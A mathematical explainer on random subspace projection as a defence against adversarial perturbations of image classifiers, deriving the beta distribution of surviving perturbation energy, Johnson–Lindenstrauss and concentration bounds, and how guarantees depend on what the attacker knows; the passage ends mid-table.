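# Random subspace projection as a defence against adversarial perturbations: the probabilistic guarantees and their assumptions

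## What is projection onto a random subspace, and why might it weaken an attack?

Random subspace projection is a proposed defence for machine-learning classifiers against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker makes to an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. The defender chooses a low-dimensional subspace at random and replaces the input, or some representation of it inside the model, with the nearest point in that subspace. This removes the part of the attacker's change that is perpendicular to the subspace. The geometry of random subspaces is well understood, so how much is removed can be worked out exactly. Whether the removal protects the classifier is harder to say, and depends heavily on what the attacker knows.

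### Perturbations and their size

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Mathematically, the input is a vector x of d numbers. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small test photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. The attacker adds a vector δ, called the perturbation, and the classifier receives x + δ. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this an evasion attack because it changes the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training.

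Without a limit on δ, the attacker could swap one picture for another. Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters*, state the attacker's problem in the usual way, as making the classifier's loss (a numerical measure of how wrong it is) as large as possible subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The two norms that matter here are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry. Dong and Xu train against perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, so each colour value may move by at most eight steps on the usual 255-step scale. Such a change is hard to see, but a perturbation that uses the full allowance in all 3,072 entries has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

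As a toy example, suppose inputs have four entries and the classifier computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, answering "A" if the result is positive and "B" if it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.1, so the answer is A. Adding δ = (−0.03, 0.03, −0.03, 0.03), which has ℓ∞ size 0.03 and ℓ2 size 0.06, lowers the score by 0.12 to −0.02 and flips the answer to B. Adding (0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) instead, which has the same size in both norms, would not change the score.

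So the damage depends much more on the noise's direction than on its size. *Training Robust Models Using Random Projection* (Nguyen, Erfani and colleagues, 2016), an early paper on the defence, measured this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial noise with a fifth of the image's length raised an undefended network's error rate from 1.94% to 75.5%. When the entries of the same noise were shuffled, which keeps its length but changes its direction, the error rate was 2.16%. A random operation might therefore disrupt an attack that depends this much on direction.

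### Frames, projectors and the uniform draw

A k-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space can be described by a d-by-k matrix A whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors in the subspace. Such a matrix is called an orthonormal frame, and its defining condition is AᵀA = I, where I is the identity matrix. The k numbers in Aᵀδ are the coordinates of δ within the subspace. The projector P = AAᵀ maps δ to the nearest point of the subspace, written as d numbers. Since ‖Pδ‖ = ‖Aᵀδ‖, the same amount of the perturbation gets through whichever version a defence passes on. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so P² = P.

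The Stiefel manifold is the set of all frames, and the Grassmann manifold, or Grassmannian, is the set of all k-dimensional subspaces. One subspace has many frames, because rotating the columns of A among themselves leaves P unchanged. Götze and Sambale (2022), in *Higher Order Concentration on Stiefel and Grassmann Manifolds*, therefore identify each subspace with its projector. The Stiefel manifold has dimension dk − k(k+1)/2, and the Grassmannian has dimension k(d − k). For planes through the origin in ordinary space (d = 3, k = 2), these dimensions are three and two. Two numbers fix the direction perpendicular to the plane, and a third gives the frame's rotation within the plane.

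"At random" still needs a distribution. The standard choice is the uniform, or Haar, distribution, the only one that no rotation of the whole space changes. Meckes (2013), in *Linear Projections of High-Dimensional Data*, builds it one vector at a time: draw the first uniformly from the unit sphere, draw the next uniformly from the unit vectors perpendicular to it, and carry on until there are k. Götze and Sambale give a recipe that is easier to program. Fill a d-by-k matrix G with independent standard normal numbers and take

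A = G(GᵀG)^(−1/2).

The columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors because AᵀA = (GᵀG)^(−1/2) GᵀG (GᵀG)^(−1/2) = I. To check uniformity, let U be any rotation. Independent normal numbers have no preferred direction, so UG has the same distribution as G. The recipe turns UG into UA, so UA has the same distribution as A, which is what uniformity requires. The projector is P = G(GᵀG)^(−1)Gᵀ, without the square root.

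Many random subspaces are not uniformly distributed. For example, keeping k randomly chosen pixels is a projection onto a random subspace, but it either preserves a one-pixel perturbation in full or removes it entirely. *GraCIAS* (2020) describes a defence that builds its subspace from randomly filtered copies of the input image, so the subspace depends on the image and on any attack already in it. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), the projection is derived from the data by design. Calculations that assume rotation invariance do not apply to any of these projections.

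### Why a fixed perturbation should fade

Suppose the attacker picks δ first and the defender then draws the subspace uniformly and independently. The fraction of δ's squared length that survives projection depends only on the angle between δ and the subspace, so we can instead fix the subspace and let δ point in a uniformly random direction. Take the subspace of the first k coordinates. The squares of a random unit vector's d coordinates add up to one, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the first k add up to k/d on average. Meckes uses this argument, and the defence relies on its result that a perturbation chosen without information about the draw keeps, on average, a fraction k/d of its squared length. The fraction kept is called the surviving energy, and in high dimensions it is seldom far from its average.

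A perturbation's length is the square root of its energy, so it shrinks by a smaller factor. If a defender projects a CIFAR-10 image from d = 3,072 dimensions onto a random subspace of k = 192, a sixteenth of the perturbation's energy survives on average, and its length typically falls to about a quarter, from 1.74 to around 0.43 in our example. Projections that keep more dimensions shrink the perturbation much less. *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi, 2021) illustrates one of its methods with digits of 28 × 28 pixels reduced to 25 × 25 numbers. There k/d is 625/784, so about 80% of a fixed perturbation's energy would get through.

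The k/d rule applies to ℓ2 size. Projection never lengthens a vector, but it can increase the size of its largest entry. For example, projecting (ε, ε) onto the line at 22.5 degrees to the first axis gives roughly (1.21ε, 0.5ε), which exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of ε even though the original perturbation was within it.

Shrinking δ does not necessarily preserve the classifier's decision, as the toy classifier shows. Suppose k = 1 and the draw gives the line through (1, 1, 1, 1). The perturbation (−0.03, 0.03, −0.03, 0.03) is perpendicular to that line, so projection removes it. But projection also turns the clean input into (0.525, 0.525, 0.525, 0.525), which has a score of exactly zero, so the evidence for "A" is lost too. If the draw instead gives the line through (1, −1, 1, −1), projection preserves both the evidence and the perturbation in full.

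### From a lemma about distances to a defence

Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, traces random projection to a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984 as a step towards a theorem about extending functions. The lemma concerns n points in d dimensions that are projected onto a uniformly random k-dimensional subspace, then multiplied by √(d/k) to undo the average shrinkage. If k is at least a constant times log n/η², then with high probability this preserves every squared distance between the points to within a factor of 1 ± η. The required k does not depend on d.

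The lemma also applies to a clean input and its perturbed copy, provided neither depends on the random draw of the subspace. The perturbation therefore keeps roughly its size relative to the data, because the k/d factor shrinks both. For projection to work as a defence, there must be some further reason why it weakens the attack more than the signal.

Johnson and Lindenstrauss used a true orthogonal projection. Later researchers dropped the requirement that the directions be perpendicular, to make the matrix simpler to compute. Piotr Indyk and Rajeev Motwani filled it with independent normal numbers, and Dimitris Achlioptas used random signs and zeros. All of these methods are called "random projection", although, as *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) points out, such a matrix is typically not a projection in the algebraic sense. Normal entries keep the rotation invariance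 that random signs lose, as *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2023) notes in its account of the lemma.

For a defence, the most important difference is scale. Carbone and colleagues use a k-by-d matrix R whose entries are normal with variance 1/k. Each of the k entries of Rδ then has variance ‖δ‖²/k, so ‖Rδ‖² averages ‖δ‖², with no factor of k/d. Whether a random projection shrinks perturbations by √(k/d) therefore depends on how the paper scales it. Their second method recovers the exact projector by mapping the projected data back to d dimensions with the pseudo-inverse of R, a generalised inverse for matrices that are not square. The combined operation is an orthogonal projector, and with G = Rᵀ it is the P of the sampling recipe.

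Nguyen and colleagues used Achlioptas's matrices but kept the original number of dimensions, so their defence, like other early ones, did not rely on discarding energy. They trained a single network on several copies of the data, one untouched and the others multiplied by different random matrices, and averaged its predictions over the same set of copies at test time. They argued that the random matrices weaken the adversarial noise by changing its direction. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2019), in *Support vector machines resilient against training data integrity attacks*, also used random projections, but to protect an older type of classifier against tampering with its training data.

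### Where the projection goes

The most obvious place to apply the projection is the input. The main method of Carbone and colleagues trains a separate classifier on the data projected by each random matrix. The ensemble then sums the predictions of these classifiers and the original network.

Dong and Xu put the randomness in the convolution filters instead. A filter is a small block of weights that slides over the image and computes a weighted sum of each patch. They replace some of the filters in a layer with random numbers from a normal distribution, leave the others trainable, and redraw the random ones at every pass through the network, which makes this a fresh draw. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adopts the same filters for medical images but describes them as fixed, which would make it a fixed draw, with one sample kept throughout. The difference becomes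 important once attackers can learn from the model's behaviour. Random filters need not reduce dimension, because a patch of r × r pixels with c channels holds r²c numbers and the construction doesn't require fewer random filters than that.

A third option is to project internal features, the activations that a layer passes on to the next. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (2020) does this to detect attacks, comparing the projected activations with typical values for each class across a series of random subspaces. Here the k/d rule applies to the change δ causes in the features, which earlier layers may have amplified before the projection.

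### Four attackers

Everything so far has assumed that δ and the subspace are independent. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026), a survey of algorithms that work from small random summaries of data, shows how badly an estimate can fail without independence. One classical method estimates the squared length of a vector x by drawing a vector s of random signs and squaring the inner product of s and x. The estimate is right on average for any x chosen independently of s, but if x equals s, the true squared length is d and the estimate is d².

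The attackers in the literature on random projection differ mainly in how much they know about the draw. In increasing order:

1. The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the draw, and perhaps not even that there is a projection. Nguyen and colleagues tested against this one. They crafted perturbations on one network and tried them on another, which they had trained on different data.
2. The distribution-aware attacker knows the model and the sampling rule, including k, but not which subspace will come up. This attacker can simulate thousands of draws and pick the δ that does best across them. Such a δ is still independent of the actual draw, so it still keeps k/d of its energy on average. The gain lies in choosing a direction that does damage even after the loss.
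3. The querying attacker sends inputs to the model and sees the labels or confidence scores that come back. Under a fixed draw every answer depends on the same subspace, and the answers can gradually give it away.
4. The fully informed attacker knows A itself, and can choose δ inside the subspace. Then Pδ = δ, and nothing is lost.

The usual terms do not separate these attackers cleanly. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge beyond, perhaps, the ability to send queries. Dong and Xu claim robustness in the white-box setting, but their attacker is only distribution-aware, because it does not know which filters the network will sample next. Woodruff and Zhou's white-box adversary is fully informed, because it sees the algorithm's internal state and all of its randomness. The k/d average holds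 against the first attacker but fails completely against the second, so anyone stating a guarantee for random projection has to specify which attacker it covers.

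## How much of a perturbation chosen in advance survives?

A random k-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space keeps a fraction k/d of a fixed perturbation's energy on average, but the fraction kept in a single draw can be far from that average. In four dimensions, a random plane keeps half the energy on average, yet every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With thousands of dimensions, the fraction varies little from draw to draw. An exact formula covers both cases and holds for any perturbation the attacker chooses independently of the subspace.

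### Exchanging the subspace and the perturbation

The exchange behind the k/d average, which fixes the subspace and randomises the perturbation instead, also gives the full distribution. The surviving fraction does not depend on the length of δ, so we can take that length to be one. Let P₀ be the projector that keeps the first k coordinates of a vector and sets the rest to zero, and let R be a uniformly random rotation. Turning the fixed subspace by R gives a uniformly random one, whose projector is P = RP₀Rᵀ. Rotations do not change lengths, so

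‖Pδ‖² = ‖RP₀Rᵀδ‖² = ‖P₀Rᵀδ‖².

Rᵀδ is a unit vector rotated uniformly at random, so it is equally likely to point in any direction. The surviving energy therefore has the same distribution as the sum of the squares of the first k coordinates of a random unit vector. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, base their proof on this equivalence, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, use it to study noise confined to a random subspace.

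The result does not depend on the direction of δ, so a perturbation optimised against a particular network shrinks by the same amount, in distribution, as random noise of the same length.

### The exact distribution

To get a random unit vector, draw d independent standard normal numbers z₁, …, z_d and divide by the length of the result. The surviving energy is then

u = (z₁² + … + z_k²) / (z₁² + … + z_d²) = X / (X + Y),

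where X is the sum of the first k squares and Y is the sum of the other d − k. These sums are independent, and each follows a chi-square distribution. Their joint density is proportional to X^(k/2−1) Y^((d−k)/2−1) e^(−(X+Y)/2).

*An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) finishes the calculation by describing the pair through its total v = X + Y and the share u. Substituting X = uv and Y = (1 − u)v, and multiplying by v for the change of variables, turns the density into

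u^(k/2−1) (1 − u)^((d−k)/2−1) × v^(d/2−1) e^(−v/2).

No factor contains both u and v, so the share is independent of the total. The part containing u is the Beta(k/2, (d−k)/2) density. For d = 4 and k = 2, both exponents are zero and the density is flat, so the share that a random plane in four dimensions retains is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

A Beta(a, b) variable has mean a/(a+b) and variance ab/((a+b)²(a+b+1)). Putting in a = k/2 and b = (d−k)/2 gives

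mean = k/d, variance = 2k(d−k) / (d²(d+2)).

*Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics* gives the same variance, written with the factor of two in the denominator. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives √(2(d−k)/(k(d+2))), which is always below √(2/k). The ratio k/d therefore determines how much energy survives on average, and k largely determines how predictable that amount is.

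*The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (Li, 2026) uses this law in a problem about energy-minimising maps from a ball to a sphere, and also calculates the averages of negative powers of the surviving length. One of these is the average of 1/u, the factor by which an attacker would have to raise the energy of δ for it to have its original strength after projection. This average is (d−2)/(k−2) when k is above two. When k is one or two, it is infinite, because such a small subspace is too often nearly perpendicular to δ.

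For complex vectors, Liu, Gao and Wang (2026), in *The Fusion Frame Phase Retrieval*, obtain Beta(k, d−k). Both parameters are twice those for real vectors because each complex coordinate counts as two real ones.

### The chance of an unlucky draw

*A stochastic subspace approach to gradient-free optimization in high dimensions* (2020) writes the chance that u falls below a given level as a regularised incomplete beta function, which ordinary statistical software can evaluate. That settles any single case, but the function does not make it easy to see how the chance changes with k. For this, Dasgupta and Gupta's bound is more useful. In the form that Fawzi and colleagues give in their appendix, it says that for any β above one,

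Pr(u ≥ β·k/d) ≤ exp((k/2)(1 − β + ln β)).

For β below one, the same expression bounds the probability that u is at most β·k/d. The expression does not depend on the total dimension d.

The ratio u is awkward to work with directly, but it exceeds β·k/d exactly when a certain weighted sum of the independent squares z₁², …, z_d² is positive. Dasgupta and Gupta bound the probability that this sum is positive by the average of an exponential of the sum. Because the squares are independent, this average is a product of d simple factors. They then choose the scale of the exponential that makes the product smallest, which gives β^(k/2) (1 + (1−β)k/(d−k))^((d−k)/2). Applying the inequality 1 + x ≤ eˣ gives the simpler bound above.

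If the defender keeps k = 300 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, which has d = 3,072, the mean surviving energy is 300/3072, or 9.8%, with a standard deviation of about 0.76 percentage points. The surviving length is about 31%, so the earlier perturbation of length 1.74 shrinks to about 0.54. For the chance that more than 1.5 times the mean energy survives, β = 1.5 and the exponent is 150 × (1 − 1.5 + 0.4055), or −14.2. The chance that more than 14.6% survives is therefore below one in a million, and below one in ten million by the unsimplified bound. By Li's formula, an attacker would need about 10.3 times the energy on average to make up for the loss, which means a perturbation roughly 3.2 times as long.

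Other choices of k for the same image give these figures:

| Dimensions kept (k) | Mean surviving energy | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Typical surviving length | Bound on the chance of exceeding 1.5 times the mean energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.15 | 5.7% | 62% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.45 | 18% | 0.9% |
| 300 | 9.8% | 0.76 | 31% | 7 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 32.6% | 1.2 | 57% | below 1 in 10²⁰ |

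When the subspace is small, the share of the perturbation's energy that survives varies more relative to its average, but this hardly matters to the defender. With k = 10, even a subspace that keeps twice the average energy removes more than 99% of the perturbation's energy. The reason not to choose such a small k is that it also damages the image.

Published bounds on these probabilities vary widely in tightness. Fawzi and colleagues also state theirs in terms of a chosen failure probability q. The probability that u is more than 1 + 2√(ln(1/q)/k) + 2 ln(1/q)/k times its mean is at most q. With k = 300 and a 1% risk on each side, their factors put u between 7.4% and 12.5%, while the beta law gives roughly 8.1% to 11.6%. Liu and colleagues prove a simpler bound for the complex case. A complex problem with 1,536 dimensions and a subspace of 150 has exactly the same beta law as our image. For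 that problem, their bound on the probability that u differs from its mean by half the mean is 1.8%, thousands of times larger than Dasgupta and Gupta's. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, quote a textbook version in which the surviving length stays within a factor 1 ± t of √(k/d) except with probability 2exp(−ct²k). The constant c is unspecified, so this version has the right scaling but gives no number for a particular image.

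### Finite lists and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

A defender who draws one subspace and reuses it for many inputs needs a guarantee that covers many perturbations at once. The union bound provides this, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. Suppose an attacker prepares one perturbation for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images before the defender draws the subspace. With k = 300, each perturbation has at most a 7 in 10 million chance of keeping more than 14.6% of its energy, so the chance that any of them does is at most 0.7%.

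The same reasoning gives the k needed for a list of N vectors and an acceptable failure probability q. Setting N exp((k/2)(1 − β + ln β)) equal to q and solving gives

k ≥ 2 ln(N/q) / (β − 1 − ln β).

For β = 1.5 this is about 21.2 × ln(N/q), so making the list ten times longer requires only 49 more dimensions. For a million perturbations and a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the required k is 585.

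The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma applies this argument to the differences between n points. Dasgupta and Gupta put an explicit figure on the k it needs:

k ≥ 4 ln n / (η²/2 − η³/3).

For any one pair of points, the rescaled squared distance then falls outside the 1 ± η range with probability at most 2/n². There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so a draw fails with probability at most 1 − 1/n, which guarantees only a 1/n chance of success. That is enough to prove that a good map exists, and to find one by drawing repeatedly and checking. A defender who draws once without checking needs a somewhat larger k. Adding 2 ln(1/q) to the numerator of the bound on k reduces the failure probability to at most q.

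Although k grows only with the logarithm of n, the constants are large relative to the dimension of small images. To preserve the squared distances among 1,000 images to within 50%, the formula gives k = 332. For 10% it gives k = 5,921, nearly twice the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, so the lemma doesn't allow any reduction in dimension for such images at that accuracy.

Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, show that a different map would not avoid the logarithm. For nearly every useful η, some sets of n vectors need on the order of log n/η² dimensions, even if the map is nonlinear. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2026) settles the upper bound over the full range of n, d and η, and improves substantially on the classical figure when η is so small that η²n is comparable to log n. Larsen and Nelson's lower bound concerns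 worst-case sets of points, so it limits how far a defender can reduce k while guaranteeing to preserve the geometry of any dataset. A particular collection of photographs may tolerate a smaller subspace.

### Why the lemma does not cover every perturbation

The perturbations within a given size limit form a continuum, so no finite list contains them all. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, explain the difficulty through the order in which the vectors and the subspace are chosen. The lemma guarantees that for each list fixed in advance, most draws of the subspace are good. The stronger claim that a typical draw is good for all vectors is false, because whenever k is smaller than d, some non-zero vectors are perpendicular to the subspace and project to zero, while every vector inside it keeps its full length.

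The same bound holds if the subspace is fixed and the perturbation's direction is random. Once the defender has drawn a 300-dimensional subspace for our image, a perturbation in a random direction has less than a one-in-a-million chance of keeping more than 14.6% of its energy. But the rare exceptions include every direction within the subspace, which is where a fully informed attacker would put δ.

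Mathematicians often reduce a continuum to a list by using a net, a finite set of directions chosen so that every other direction lies close to one of them. Liu and colleagues use a net of at most 9^(2d) points for complex vectors, and the corresponding count for real vectors is 9^d. For an image with d = 3,072 dimensions, the logarithm of 9^d is about 6,750, so the formula for lists would require k to be roughly 143,000, more than 46 times d. No valid calculation could give a k below d, because the statement to be proved is false for every such k.

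Liu and colleagues obtain a result that holds for all directions at once by averaging many independent projections. When the number of projections is a large enough multiple of d/k, their average is close to k/d times the identity matrix. A defender who averaged projected images in this way would shrink every perturbation to about k/d of its length. The image would shrink by the same factor, so the output would be the attacked image with lower contrast.

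The guarantee can also cover some infinite sets of perturbations. All multiples of one vector count as a single perturbation, because the surviving fraction doesn't depend on length. For example, brightening every pixel by the same amount counts once, however large the amount. Freksen cites results by Klartag and Mendelson, by Dirksen, and by Bourgain, Dirksen and Nelson in which the required k depends on statistical properties of the set instead of the number of points in it. Such a result could cover an attacker restricted to a few kinds of change at a moderate k. A limit on length alone still allows perturbations in all d dimensions.

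### The data shrink too

The lemma also limits how much the size of δ can change relative to the distances between images. If the list of points includes two clean images x and x′ and the perturbed image x + δ, and the draw succeeds, then projection multiplies both ‖δ‖² and ‖x − x′‖² by factors between (1−η)k/d and (1+η)k/d. The ratio ‖δ‖/‖x − x′‖ therefore changes by a factor of at most √((1+η)/(1−η)). In our example, if two images are 10 units apart and the perturbation has length 1.74, then after projection the images are about 3.1 apart and the perturbation is about 0.54 long, still roughly 17% of the distance between them. When δ is perpendicular to the difference between the images, the beta law implies that the ratio typically changes by only about 5%.

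*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) accounts for this effect in a proof about how large a network must be to memorise data robustly. Projecting the data first makes the network smaller, but it also shrinks the separation between data points by a factor of about √(k/d).

Random projection also approximately preserves angles. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) notes that the inner product of vectors u and v equals ½(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖u − v‖²), so a map that nearly preserves these three lengths nearly preserves the inner product. If a perturbation chosen in advance points clearly from one image towards another, its projection usually still points from the first projected image towards the second.

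## What do the general bounds for quadratic forms add?

The beta law gives the exact distribution of the energy that a single fixed perturbation keeps. Analysing a projection defence also requires other quantities, such as how much the random subspace overlaps with the directions an attacker favours, or how sharply a classifier's score curves within the subspace. These seldom have a convenient exact distribution, but like the surviving energy they are quadratic forms, for which general inequalities exist. The inequalities apply widely, but their constants are very large, and the one for random frames is vacuous for a single perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image.

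### Three quantities of the same form

A quadratic form in a random frame A is a sum of products of pairs of entries of A, each with a fixed coefficient. To write it compactly, stack the k columns of A into one list, vec(A), of dk numbers, and put the coefficients into a symmetric dk-by-dk matrix M. Then

f(A) = vec(A)ᵀ M vec(A).

Götze and Sambale use the symmetries of the uniform distribution to show that the entries of A are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1/d. The average of f is therefore tr(M)/d, where the trace tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M.

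The surviving energy ‖Aᵀδ‖² is a quadratic form because it is the sum of aᵀ(δδᵀ)a over the columns a of A. Its matrix M is I_k ⊗ δδᵀ, which has k copies of δδᵀ down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace of M is k‖δ‖², so the average surviving energy is k/d of the perturbation's energy, as before.

Suppose the attacker's perturbations all lie in a fixed k-dimensional subspace F with projector P_F, such as a space of smooth brightness changes. The overlap of F with the random subspace is ‖P_F A‖², which equals tr(P P_F). It is also the total energy that the random projection keeps from k perpendicular unit perturbations spanning F.

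Over a short step v, a smooth score changes by approximately a linear term plus a curvature term, ½vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). A step inside the subspace has the form v = Aw, where w holds its k coordinates, so the curvature term becomes ½wᵀAᵀHAw, which is quadratic in A.

The bounds use two norms of M. The Hilbert–Schmidt norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The operator norm is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector, which for a symmetric matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value.

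| Quantity | Form | M | Average | Hilbert–Schmidt norm | Operator norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving energy | ‖Aᵀδ‖² | I_k ⊗ δδᵀ | k‖δ‖²/d | √k ‖δ‖² | ‖δ‖² |
| Overlap with F | ‖P_F A‖² | I_k ⊗ P_F | k²/d | k | 1 |
| Curvature along Aw | wᵀAᵀHAw | wwᵀ ⊗ H | ‖w‖² tr(H)/d | ‖w‖² ‖H‖_HS | ‖w‖² ‖H‖_op |

The last row assumes that w does not depend on the random draw of A. A projected perturbation breaks this assumption because its coordinates are w = Aᵀδ. The curvature term δᵀPHPδ then has degree four in the entries of A. One solution is to treat this term as a function of the projector P, in which it is quadratic, and use the Grassmannian version of Götze and Sambale's results. The other is to bound the curvature for every w at once, which requires the operator-norm bounds at the end of this section.

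### What smoothness alone gives

The simplest general bound uses nothing about f except how fast it can change. Call f L-Lipschitz if its values at two frames never differ by more than L times the Hilbert–Schmidt norm of the difference between the frames. For such a function, Götze and Sambale quote the standard result

Pr(f − average of f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(d−1)t² / (8L²)).

The same bound holds on the Grassmannian with 16 in place of 8, because the map A ↦ AAᵀ can stretch distances by a factor of up to √2. Götze and Sambale obtain this factor, which doesn't depend on k, by working with the principal angles between the two subspaces. The triangle inequality would give 2√k instead, and the bound would get worse as the subspace grows.

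For a unit perturbation δ, the surviving energy is a linear function of P with L = 1, so the Grassmannian bound applies directly. With d = 3,072 and k = 300, the chance that the energy exceeds its mean by half is at most 0.63. The surviving length ‖Aᵀδ‖, which is also 1-Lipschitz, gives a tighter bound. Its average is at most √(k/d) = 0.3125, and 50% more energy means a length of at least √1.5 × 0.3125, so the length has to exceed its average by at least 0.070. The Stiefel bound on that probability is exp(−3071 × 0.070² / 8), or about 0.15. The length gives a tighter bound because the energy changes fastest at frames that keep far more of δ than a typical draw does, and the energy's L has to be large enough to cover those frames.

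For overlaps the smoothness bound is much more useful. Götze and Sambale apply it to the squared distance ‖P − P_F‖², which equals 2k minus twice the overlap. Translated into overlaps, their result is

Pr(|overlap − k²/d| ≥ s) ≤ 2 exp(−(d−1)s² / (16k)).

If F has 300 dimensions in our CIFAR-10 example, the mean overlap is 29.3, and the chance that the overlap differs from it by 5 or more is about 2 in 10 million. Otherwise, the perpendicular directions that span F keep between 8.1% and 11.4% of their energy on average. This holds for any 300-dimensional F that the attacker chose before the draw, but some individual directions inside F may keep far more than the average.

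### The Hanson–Wright inequality and its version for frames

A quadratic form changes slowly at most frames and quickly at a few, and a single constant L cannot reflect that. The classical tool that does is the Hanson–Wright inequality of 1971. Let X be a vector of independent entries with mean zero, variance one and tails no heavier than a normal variable's, up to scale. Then

Pr(|XᵀMX − tr(M)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(1/C) min(t²/‖M‖²_HS, t/‖M‖_op)),

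where C depends on how heavy the tails are.

The two terms in the minimum correspond to two ways the quadratic form can deviate from its mean. If the entries are normal, we can rotate the coordinates to make M diagonal, and the deviation becomes a sum of terms λᵢ(zᵢ² − 1), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M. Small deviations come from many small contributions of the same sign. The sum has variance 2‖M‖²_HS, so its tail is initially close to Gaussian, with t² in the exponent. A large deviation is more likely to come from one large zᵢ² on the largest eigenvalue, and the tail of a squared normal variable falls off only as exp(−t/2). This second case determines the bound once t exceeds ‖M‖²_HS/‖M‖_op.

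*An Elementary Proof of The Hanson-Wright Inequality* (Ziemann, 2025) simplifies the proof by avoiding decoupling, the step in earlier proofs that replaces one copy of X with an independent one. It instead treats the off-diagonal part of the quadratic form as a sum revealed one entry at a time, which gives better constants.

The entries of a frame are uncorrelated but not independent, since the columns have to be perpendicular unit vectors, so the classical inequality does not apply to them. Theorem 7.1 of Götze and Sambale supplies three replacements. In the notation used here, the first is

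Pr(|f(A) − tr(M)/d| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(1/C) min((d−2)²t²/‖M‖²_HS, (d−2)t/‖M‖_op)), with C = 128e²/ln 2 ≈ 1,364.

This bound has the same form as the classical inequality, except that t is multiplied by d − 2 because the entries of a frame have variance 1/d.

Version 1 ignores the constraint AᵀA = I, which can make its bound much looser. For example, if M is the identity, f(A) is the sum of the squared entries of A, which is always k, but version 1 still allows for deviations. The other two versions measure change only along the manifold. Version 2 replaces ‖M‖_HS with the root-mean-square size of the part of f's gradient that points along the manifold, and makes a similar change to the operator norm. Both replacements are zero when M is the identity. Version 3 also uses derivatives along the manifold but is closer in form to the classical inequality. The factor (d−2)² in its first term becomes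 (d−2−8k)², which in our example reduces 3,070² to 670². Its proof requires k to be below about d/8.

When M consists of k copies of a matrix B, subtracting tr(B)/d from each diagonal entry of B repairs version 1. Because AᵀA = I, this removes only a constant from f.

### How the proof works

The proof rests on a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which limits how unevenly a function can be distributed in terms of how steep it is. For functions on the Stiefel manifold, Götze and Sambale obtain

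Ent(f²) ≤ (8/(d−2)) × the average of |∇f|²,

where the entropy Ent(g) is the average of g ln g minus ḡ ln ḡ, with ḡ the average of g. It is zero for a constant function and grows as the values spread out.

The inequality for frames follows from one already known for the group of rotations. A uniform frame is the first k columns of a uniform rotation, and dropping columns never increases a distance, so the inequality carries over with the same constant. On the Grassmannian the constant doubles, again because of the √2. The argument fails at k = d because the d-by-d orthogonal matrices form two separate pieces, rotations and reflections. A function equal to 0 on one piece and 1 on the other has zero gradient everywhere but is not constant.

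The next step converts the inequality into bounds on high moments. Applying it once to f and once more to the length of f's gradient gives, for a form with its average subtracted and any p ≥ 2,

‖f‖_p ≤ √(4(p−1)/(d−2)) × ‖∇f‖₂ + (4(p−1)/(d−2)) × ‖f″‖_op.

Here ‖f‖_p is the p-th root of the average of |f|^p, ‖∇f‖₂ is the root-mean-square gradient, and f″ is the matrix of second derivatives, which is 2M for a quadratic form. By Markov's inequality, the probability that |f| reaches t is at most (‖f‖_p/t)^p. When p is chosen to suit t, the term that grows like √p produces the t² regime and the term that grows like p produces the linear one.

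This route has the advantage of not using the distribution of f, but it is also the reason the constant is poor. On the sphere, where k = 1, the best possible Sobolev constant is 1/(d−1), while the general argument uses 4/(d−2) and so loses about a factor of four at the start. Converting moments to probabilities then introduces the e² and the ln 2.

### Three bounds on the same event

We can compare the methods by asking how likely a unit perturbation, with d = 3,072 and k = 300, is to keep at least 1.5 times its mean energy. The deviation is t = 0.5 × 300/3072, or 0.0488. In version 1, the t² term is (3070 × 0.0488)²/300 = 74.9 and the linear term is 149.9. The bound uses the smaller term, and dividing it by 1,364 gives an exponent of 0.055.

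| Method | Upper bound on the probability |
|---|---|
| Tail bound from the exact law (Dasgupta and Gupta) | 0.0000007 |
| Lipschitz bound on the length | 0.15 |
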